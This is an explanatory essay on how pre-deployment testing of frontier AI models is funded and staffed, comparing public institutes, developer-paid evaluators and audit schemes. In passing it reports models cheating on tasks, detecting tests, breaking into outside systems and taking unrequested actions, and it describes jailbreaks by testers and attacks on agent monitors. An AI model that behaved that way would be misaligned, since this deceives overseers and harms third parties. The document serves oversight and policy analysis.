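# Funding and Staffing Pre-Deployment AI Testing Without a Large State Agency

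## What pre-deployment testing requires and who can provide it

Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model before its release or wide use to find out what dangerous things it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. The dangers include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. A small number of companies develop the general-purpose models concerned. They do much of the testing themselves, but they also let in public institutes, non-profits and commercial firms. This outside testing depends largely on the developers' consent. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," a former tester, Lawrence Chan, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

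For outside testing to become routine, someone has to pay the testers, someone has to choose them, and enough capable people have to want the job. How hard that is depends on what the work involves.

### One model, from request to report

Suppose a fictional developer, Northlight, wants to release a model called Lumen in six weeks and asks an outside tester to examine it. They agree on which versions the tester will see, what it will look for and what it may publish.

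A well-prepared tester does much of the work before receiving the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of its first year of testing, describes a form of preregistration in which staff design, review and approve the experiments in advance. They even draft the report, including the kinds of headline statement they expect to make. They do this because the model may arrive only days before release.

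The tester first measures Lumen's abilities, usually with automated tests. Lumen answers a large set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by specialists. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from public bodies in nine countries and the European Union, tells testers to check a sample of the grades against human judgement. It also warns against using questions that the model may have seen in training, or tests so easy that all the leading models score highly. For longer tasks, the tester gives Lumen software tools and a goal, such as breaking into a practice computer and finding a hidden string of text that proves it succeeded.

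A low score can mean that Lumen lacks the ability or that the tester failed to bring it out. Testers therefore try to get the model's best performance by rewording prompts, adding tools or training it further, which is called "elicitation". They tune these methods on one set of tasks and score the model on another, because scoring it on the same tasks would overstate its ability.

If Lumen turns out to be unexpectedly much better than earlier models at troubleshooting laboratory work, the tiers that UK AISI was piloting would call for slower and more manual testing. The automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the write-up. The next tier adds tailored elicitation and some probing by experts, which takes another week or two. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and can include an "uplift" study, which compares people who do a task with the model's help to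 people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

The tester checks the safeguards next. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, describes the same order in its members' internal work, with capabilities first and mitigations second. The tester tries to persuade Lumen to answer requests it should refuse, or tries to get past the filters around it. If an attack works, Northlight can fix the weakness and the tester can try again.

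Testing also has to cover how Lumen tends to behave when it has a choice, which is separate from what it is able to do. It may deceive its user, hide a mistake or cheat. When METR (2026), a non-profit tester, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its ability. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. Some models also detect that they are being tested, so testers cannot be sure how they would act outside a test.

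Finally, the tester writes a report on what it examined, how it examined it, what it found and what it could not determine. Northlight checks the draft for trade secrets. It then decides whether to release Lumen, and the tester has no vote in that decision.

### What the tester needs

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model from information about it and time to test it. With "black-box" access, the tester sends queries and reads the outputs. "Grey-box" access opens part of the model's internal workings, and "white-box" access opens all of them and lets the tester retrain the model. Most outside testers get black-box access. Deeper access lowers the risk of a false negative (missing a dangerous ability the model has), but it also gives a careless or dishonest tester more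 to leak. The version tested matters even with black-box access, because a tester who sees only the release version of Lumen, with its refusals switched on, cannot tell how dangerous the model would be if the safeguards failed.

Testers often have very little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the published figures up to April 2026, using research done by an AI model and spot-checked by a person. METR had three weeks to test GPT-5 in 2025. AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the tester Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because designing the experiments would have taken too long. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such work. Many developers publish no figure, so these cases may not be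 typical.

Testers can run out of computing power before they run out of time. Testers told Axios that they often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Testing teams also need engineers who can build and debug the tests, and specialists in biology or hacking who can tell whether the model's answers are useful or only sound plausible. Few people can do either job at this level, and AI developers also want to hire them.

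Security measures have to protect both the developer's information and the tester's. AISI restricts each exercise to a named list of staff and gives both the company and the exercise code names. The tester also needs to keep its questions from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them. Anthropic has addressed this by giving outside testers a connection that stores none of their queries, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

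The last requirement is freedom to report. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR changed no conclusions as a result, but it told readers that OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. It also told them not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further, calling for full editorial control, redaction only for a limited time and on narrow grounds, and funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

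### Testing a model and auditing a company

A test of Lumen examines the model itself, while an audit of Northlight checks whether the company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules and the law. An audit may include model tests but doesn't have to, and it usually follows a fixed schedule. Many recent laws and bills concern audits. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois will require large developers to undergo an audit every year from 2028, and that a bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months. If Northlight released Lumen a week after its annual audit, the public could use the model for most of a year before the next one. The EU code comes closer to testing, since it calls for signatories to provide a report on each model before release,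 including any external evaluations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

A test alone can also miss problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer has many models at once, and that a clean result for the flagship reveals little about an internal version with fewer restrictions. To address this, the paper proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far a reader may rely on an audit.

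| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | What can still escape | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, in several versions, plus some internal information | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the models' internal workings, safety documents, decision records, staff | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Cooling-off periods between jobs; income from varied sources |
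| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Payment from a source other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware, tamper-evident logs, sites at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several independently selected teams, probably with government involved |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000 for the lightest engagement to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The last column matters most for funding, because at AAL-3 the company under audit may no longer pay the auditor.

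Some testers now think that testing just before release is too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this, and that outsiders should work inside the developer during training. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a first attempt, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Embedding testers makes staffing harder, because a tester who spends four months at one company is not available to the others.

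### Five functions and one large agency

Every test involves five functions. Someone sets the standards for what to test and what result is too dangerous. Someone chooses the tester, someone pays, and someone does the testing. Then someone acts on the result by releasing the model, delaying it or stopping it.

Developers currently do most of the work that pre-deployment testing requires. Kalkar and colleagues observe that developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. Developers also decide whether to release the model. Under the Anthropic policy that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy made that decision and informed the board before the release.

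A large state agency would take over all five. The usual template is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which employs thousands of people, decides what evidence a drug maker must submit and can keep a drug off the market. Even the FDA leaves most drug trials to manufacturers and reviews their data, so an AI agency that ran its own tests would do more of the testing itself than the FDA does.

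The attraction of such an agency is that it would have the authority to examine a model without relying on the developer's goodwill, and to refuse a release. Governments also hold secret information about weapons and hostile groups that private testers lack. Supporters can point to the history of medicines. The United States began requiring approval before sale only after a toxic preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 1937.

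Critics of government testing object to its cost and to civil-service rules that make hiring slower and pay less flexible than at AI developers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can build and maintain the necessary expertise as fast as AI changes. They also worry about concentrating power in a government that controls every test, since it could misuse the tests or neglect them when its politics change. They want private auditors to do the testing, while public authorities set minimum requirements and punish negligence.

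Any testing arrangement, public or private, can fail in two ways. One is capture, in which the judgement of a tester or overseer bends towards the interests of those it checks or those who control it. Capture need not involve a bribe. Chan's remark to Axios that testers "have to stay on their good side" describes the ordinary form, and a public institute can feel the same pressure from a minister. The other is competence risk, the danger that an honest tester lacks the skill, staff, tools or time to find problems and issues a reassuring report anyway. Even the entry requirements for testers are unsettled. In June 2026 the European Commission was still asking experts, in its *Call for participants* (2026), what qualifications and independence outside testers should have. Reducing one risk can increase the other, since a tester that takes no money from developers may be unable to afford the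 people it needs.

Six alternatives to the large agency divide the five functions differently, and some of them can be combined:

- Small public institutes, such as AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, test models with taxpayers' money and a specialist staff.
- In the developer-pays model, each developer chooses and pays its own outside tester.
- A user fee charges the developer for the review of its own product, or for holding a licence.
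- A levy charges the whole industry by size or activity, and the money can go into a pooled fund whose administrator selects and pays the testers.
- A self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry's members, sets rules for them and enforces those rules, often under government supervision.
- Accredited private testers, which American bills call independent verification organisations (IVOs), compete for work once a government or a body it recognises has licensed them.

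## Small public institutes funded by taxpayers

A small public institute can test a model and report what it finds, but it cannot license the model or stop its release. The British and American governments set up the first two in 2023. By late 2026, the budget of Britain's AISI was rising and the prime minister had quoted its warnings to Parliament, while its American counterpart, CAISI, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

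### The case for a modest institute

A taxpayer-funded institute does not depend on developers for contracts, and its staff earn the same salaries whether or not they find a dangerous flaw. In the account of its first year, UK AISI argues that outside testers gain legitimacy from having no conflict of interest, including when they choose which risks to examine. A developer that hires its own tester can influence that choice by deciding what to pay for.

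Governments' secret information also helps them decide which tests are worth running. If a model gives a correct answer about growing a pathogen, whether the answer matters depends on which step currently holds hostile groups back, and much of what is known about those obstacles is secret. AISI's staff trace the steps from a model's capability to the harm that could follow, then write tests for those steps, a process they call "risk modelling". A public institute can build a test around an intelligence finding without revealing the finding to the developer.

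CAISI works in a similar way, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement from its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from across government, regularly gives feedback. Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which many outside testers never see.

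Other people can reuse what a public institute builds. The AI Security Institute (AISI) writes its tests in Inspect, a free software framework it created, so universities and private testers don't have to build their own. A public institute can also run comparisons that any single developer has little reason to fund. By testing many companies' models on hacking tasks, AISI found that two recent "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have before an ability seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone.

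The immaturity of AI testing is also an argument for keeping such an institute small and limiting its powers at first. AISI judged after its first year that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. If nobody can yet issue a trustworthy certificate, an institute loses little by only measuring and reporting, and a government can set one up without waiting for a new law.

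### AISI's money, staff and legal position

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park. By May 2026 it had about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That sum probably covers several years. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British annual budget. This implies that AISI spends around $80 million, or £60 million, a year, so £360 million would last six years.

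In *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (October 2026), HM Treasury promised AISI an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. Public money alone, however, does not guarantee a tester's independence. The same package gives £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the lab with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is not to test those companies' models. But a public tester also needs a great deal of computing, and if the government accepted the same kind of help for AISI, developers would be helping to fund the tests of their own models.

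AISI recruits from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Salaries below senior leadership are capped at £145,000, and many staff turned down far larger offers from AI companies for what some call a government "tour of duty". The chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Public funding removes the need for commercial clients, but staff can still bring commercial interests that someone has to police.

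AISI is legally a directorate of a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell its researchers how they train their leading models. Ministers can change its name or priorities, as they did in February 2025 when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Parliament has even less control over it. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, promised in a 2025 letter to keep both Houses informed of its work. In September 2026 the chair of a Commons committee complained to AISI's director that AISI had left a July request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI then offered fell during a recess, Byrne (2026) wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. The episode was small, but the committee wanted the evidence for an inquiry and could only ask again.

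### What AISI has found

AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, according to The New York Times. A Times reporter watched four specialists ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of automated variations of the request, and it eventually gave them full instructions. The same team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. AISI passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

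Developers also attack their own safeguards, so these weaknesses remained after whatever testing the companies did first. This is good evidence that outside testing adds something, but weaker evidence that the developers were unaware of the problem, since a company may know that a determined attacker can get through and release the model anyway. Researchers outside state institutes can also find gaps of this kind. Academics in Italy got a model to give bomb-related instructions by writing the request as a poem.

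AISI became widely known through a case in which the developer had already seen the danger. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any model AISI had tested before, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026). AISI also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would usually need 20 hours.

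AISI's contribution here was to confirm the claim about hacking independently. A company that calls its own product too dangerous to sell may be suspected of advertising, but AISI had nothing to sell. The British government was already acting on the same concern. In mid-April, two ministers told business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats*, that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). Two weeks later Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

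AISI has also published research on how chatbots can shift people's political opinions, and its testers have caught AI agents taking actions that nobody asked for. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter he had received from AISI's two directors when he spoke to a parliamentary committee, and called for an international agreement on AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The directors told Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also thought, while "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could outrun people's capacity to control them. AISI published De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on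 its website the same day.

AISI can influence a prime minister, but its effect on any particular release is much harder to establish. The New York Times reported that much of its research is never made public and goes only to selected companies and parts of government. Withholding a working method of attack is reasonable, but the secrecy also prevents the public from knowing how often companies made changes because of AISI, how often they declined to, and whether a serious finding ever delayed a launch.

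### Losing access and getting it back

AISI tests unreleased models with their developers' permission, an arrangement that worked well for a while. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Early in September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without submitting it to AISI. Jones reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Over the summer the US government had temporarily banned exports of the model's previous generation, after the Commerce Department raised concerns that users could bypass its safeguards. OpenAI was still cooperating with AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson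 said in AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, which came in the same week as the release of Mythos 5.1.

Later that month, it emerged that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official said this was "because they're American companies." The aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Anthropic's decision had already raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced AI, as Ruberry noted in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

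On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

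AISI, the best-funded tester of its kind, missed a leading model before release for reasons unrelated to its budget or skill, and ministers had to negotiate with another government to restore the arrangement. Some people conclude that Britain should stop relying on goodwill. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, points out that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a law would help with models on sale in Britain, but less with one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

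### CAISI up to May 2026

The Biden administration established CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order. In 2024 the institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and observers expected it to shift from safety towards speeding up AI. It kept testing models anyway, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

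The centre's $10 million a year is very little for this work. At the rough prices Brundage and colleagues gave for private audits, the whole sum would buy about 33 of the lightest engagements and leave nothing for research. AP called the centre "tiny" and reported that staff had been leaving.

In April 2026 CAISI's new director, former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, reportedly lost the job after four days, and Chris Fall took over. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. The agreements cover tests before and after release, along with joint research. They remain voluntary, and their stated purposes include "driving voluntary product improvements" and informing the government about where AI stands internationally.

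NIST announced at the same time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. That is a lot of testing for an office with that budget. But the figure may include work on models already on the market, and NIST did not say which models CAISI tested, what it found or what the developers did next.

CAISI's best-known public findings concern the Chinese company DeepSeek. In evaluations of DeepSeek's models published in September 2025 and May 2026, CAISI reported significant security vulnerabilities that the developer had not fixed and that American businesses might otherwise have built into their own products. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need permission to test them. The public learned more from these tests than from the tests for which American developers gave CAISI privileged access.

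### The American tests become secret

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate process for measuring how well advanced models can hack. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part are asked to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it even to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. That could give testers much more time than the three working days AISI had to test Claude Opus 4.6.

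A week later The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials on 26 June about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and the protection of national security, but argued that published research helps everyone who builds or tests AI. He asked the officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". In August other members of Congress were asking why CAISI's reports had stopped, and in November AP reported that they had not resumed.

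The US administration finalised its voluntary cyber tests in early August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers during testing. A White House official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). The tests cover hacking but not biological weapons or most of the ways a model can misbehave.

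Secrecy is easiest to defend for tests like these, because developers could train their models on published questions and detailed results could show attackers what to try. The stronger complaint is that the testers lack an independent check. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no outsider has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure premises and technical staff, and which do not depend on developers' money because their contracts restrict outside work. Government officials with security clearance would still make the final decision. Adding another assessor would take time and money, but the results could be checked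 independently while staying secret.

### Who CAISI answers to

Fall resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to act as CAISI's director as well. By October the administration had renamed the centre again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It also planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. The three officials would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd had written to both in June, and the Commerce secretary had invited them to help manage the centre about six months before. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown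 the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decision-making.

AP, citing two anonymous former officials, reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worried that political staff might alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more funding and support.

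Both readings could be right. AP reported a fear that findings could be altered, but no case in which they were. But because the reports are no longer public, an outsider would be unlikely to spot one. Before June, a researcher who doubted a CAISI result on DeepSeek could download the model and try to repeat the test.

### Sharing the work with a company

A small institute can do more by having a company build the tests. In February 2025 the US institute and Scale AI, a company that builds testing tools for governments and businesses, announced that they would develop new tests together. Under the original plan a developer of any size could have Scale test its model and then choose whether to share the results with the government. Scale AI argued that governments would otherwise have to build their own testing infrastructure, which would be slow and expensive.

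The first product appeared on 28 October 2026, about 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The government chose chemistry, experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctorates reviewed them. Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67 per cent.

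The more useful finding was that, contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when they rated a question as risky and of little benefit. They usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Developers who test only with openly harmful requests could easily miss this.

DualChem therefore adds to what CAISI can do, and Scale has not published the questions. But the arrangement loses some of the advantages that justify a public institute. Scale works for private clients as well as governments, and under the original plan a developer could keep a bad result from the government. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. To do that, it needs enough experts of its own to tell a good test from a poor one.

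Other countries have made less of their own testing public. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed institutes broadly like AISI. Australia opened its centre in 2026, the year after a visit by Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer. Smaller institutes can contribute by agreeing on methods that each can use without repeating the others' work, as in the wider network's guidance on automated testing, but this does not give any of them access to unreleased American models.

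### Can a law protect a public tester from politics?

Critics of the model argue that a publicly funded tester still depends on its funder. A minister may sideline it if its findings embarrass the government, just as a developer may drop a tester whose findings hurt sales. CAISI is an example. An executive order led to its creation, and within a few months of 2026 a different administration went through two directors, renamed the centre and reportedly ordered it to stop publishing. None of this required a vote in Congress.

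AISI has fared much better, with no stronger legal protection. A Conservative government founded it, Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, and Burnham's government increased its funding. Steady political support has helped AISI, but this record does not show that it could survive losing that support. The November letter is a poor test because the directors' warning suited a prime minister who wanted an international agreement on AI. A harder test would be a finding that a model the government had just bought for the health service was unsafe.

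The usual reply is to give the institute a statutory mandate and multi-year funding. The statute could require the institute to publish at least a summary of every test within a fixed period, with a narrow exception for dangerous details. It could also give the director a fixed term and allow dismissal only for stated reasons. Committing money for five years would make it harder to punish the institute for an unwelcome report in the next budget. If CAISI had worked under such rules, the administration would have had to go through Congress or openly break the law to do much of what it did in 2026.

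AP's article compares AI testing to car safety testing. Under a mandate from Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. This shows that government testing with open results can become routine. But anyone can buy a car once it is on sale, while outside testers can't examine an unreleased AI model unless its developer chooses to share it.

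An institute with more formal independence from politicians might also find it harder to get a warning to the prime minister. AISI's findings carry weight partly because its staff work so close to ministers. Leung, for example, advised the previous prime minister, and in September 2026 became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The officials who want CAISI nearer the White House make much the same argument, but it is less persuasive now that CAISI has stopped publishing.

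On balance, the reply succeeds against the interference CAISI has suffered, because officials were able to interfere freely only while no law protected the body. It does not solve the problem AISI faced in September. Even with a fixed-term director and five years of funding, AISI would still have lacked access to Mythos 5.1, because a statute that protects an institute from its own government does not require developers to open their models.

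## Evaluators chosen and paid by developers

A developer that picks its own evaluator decides who gets access, so no government has to bargain for it as Britain did for AISI. Most outside testing works this way. Developers either opt in to an evaluation or commission and pay for one, as Kalkar and colleagues describe. Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money needs the developer's permission to test its models.

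### The case for direct engagement

The main attraction of this arrangement is that it can start quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic announced an agreement with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September, and by 15 October it had started giving access to a team from METR, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). None of this required a statute, a definition of an advanced model or a new office. Illinois has already passed its law on annual audits, but developers do not have to undergo them until 2028.

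An evaluator the developer trusts may also see more than a public body does. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the material would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to evaluators and has them share evidence and conclusions with the public. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic, the company provided unredacted internal documents, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees, according to METR (2025). AISI's researchers, by comparison, do not learn how developers train their leading models.

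The developer can also benefit, because it can fix the weaknesses an invited evaluator finds before an agent or a hacker exploits them. In March 2026, a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several new weaknesses (outlined in METR's *Updates*).

### Donations, fees and free computing

METR is funded mostly by donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and AISI. A technical assistance contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of leading AI companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71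 million in commitments over the previous six months. That is seven times CAISI's yearly allocation, although the donors may pay over several years. METR's website lists 25 technical staff.

METR does accept "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text by which developers measure and charge for the use of their models, so this is free computing, which METR uses for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier statement, already mentions computing credits from the companies with which METR ran its first informal pilots. Without such support, a tester that runs models many times on long tasks would face a large bill, and donors cannot buy it access to an unreleased model. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in each report.

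Commercial firms have to earn a return. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive people, and Irregular specialises in models' hacking abilities. Irregular raised $80 million from investors in 2025, which can fund a young company for a while. But only a handful of developers have unreleased frontier models to test, so a firm that loses one of them as a client loses a large part of its market. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. At present developers negotiate each contract separately and the public rarely sees the terms, so readers of a commercial evaluation will usually struggle to find out what the developer paid or what the firm agreed to leave out.

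Large consultancies have entered the market too. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and skip issues such as how often a model writes software with security holes.

The biggest agreement so far is Accenture's with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the work as attacking models to find their weaknesses, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, so the money is not simply a fee. The investment would average at least $200 million a year from each, compared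 with roughly $80 million a year for the whole of AISI.

Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty had about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). It had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on AI safety, according to eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026). Most of its staff presumably serve other clients, but even a quarter of them would be four times METR's technical staff. That size is an advantage for a developer that wants evaluators on site all year.

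Accenture's other business with Anthropic gives it a conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Anthropic, in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group, launched a joint service for corporate clients and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. An alarming finding about Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales as well as its relationship with the company paying for the evaluation.

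In its October update, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may well pass that test as written. But it has a dedicated practice built around selling Claude, so it seems less likely to pass a test of whether it has something to lose. Anthropic has conceded part of the point. Stanciuc reported that the company says the money should come from a pooled or government source, but is funding the evaluation directly because no such source exists yet.

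### Bad news that reached the public

A sceptic might expect an evaluator chosen by the developer to publish only praise. METR's record in 2026 contradicts this.

In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR extra non-public material for its review. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This was a criticism of the argument and did not mean that METR thought the risk was high. METR published the original review together with an updated one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, and said it would publish a further update if the final changes affected its opinion (METR, 2026).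 Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before, so the criticism evidently did not end the relationship.

Other reviews were less critical. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted version, dated 3 March 2026, of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published on 12 March, found the evidence generally clear, called for more analysis in places, and covered the redactions Anthropic was making for the public version.

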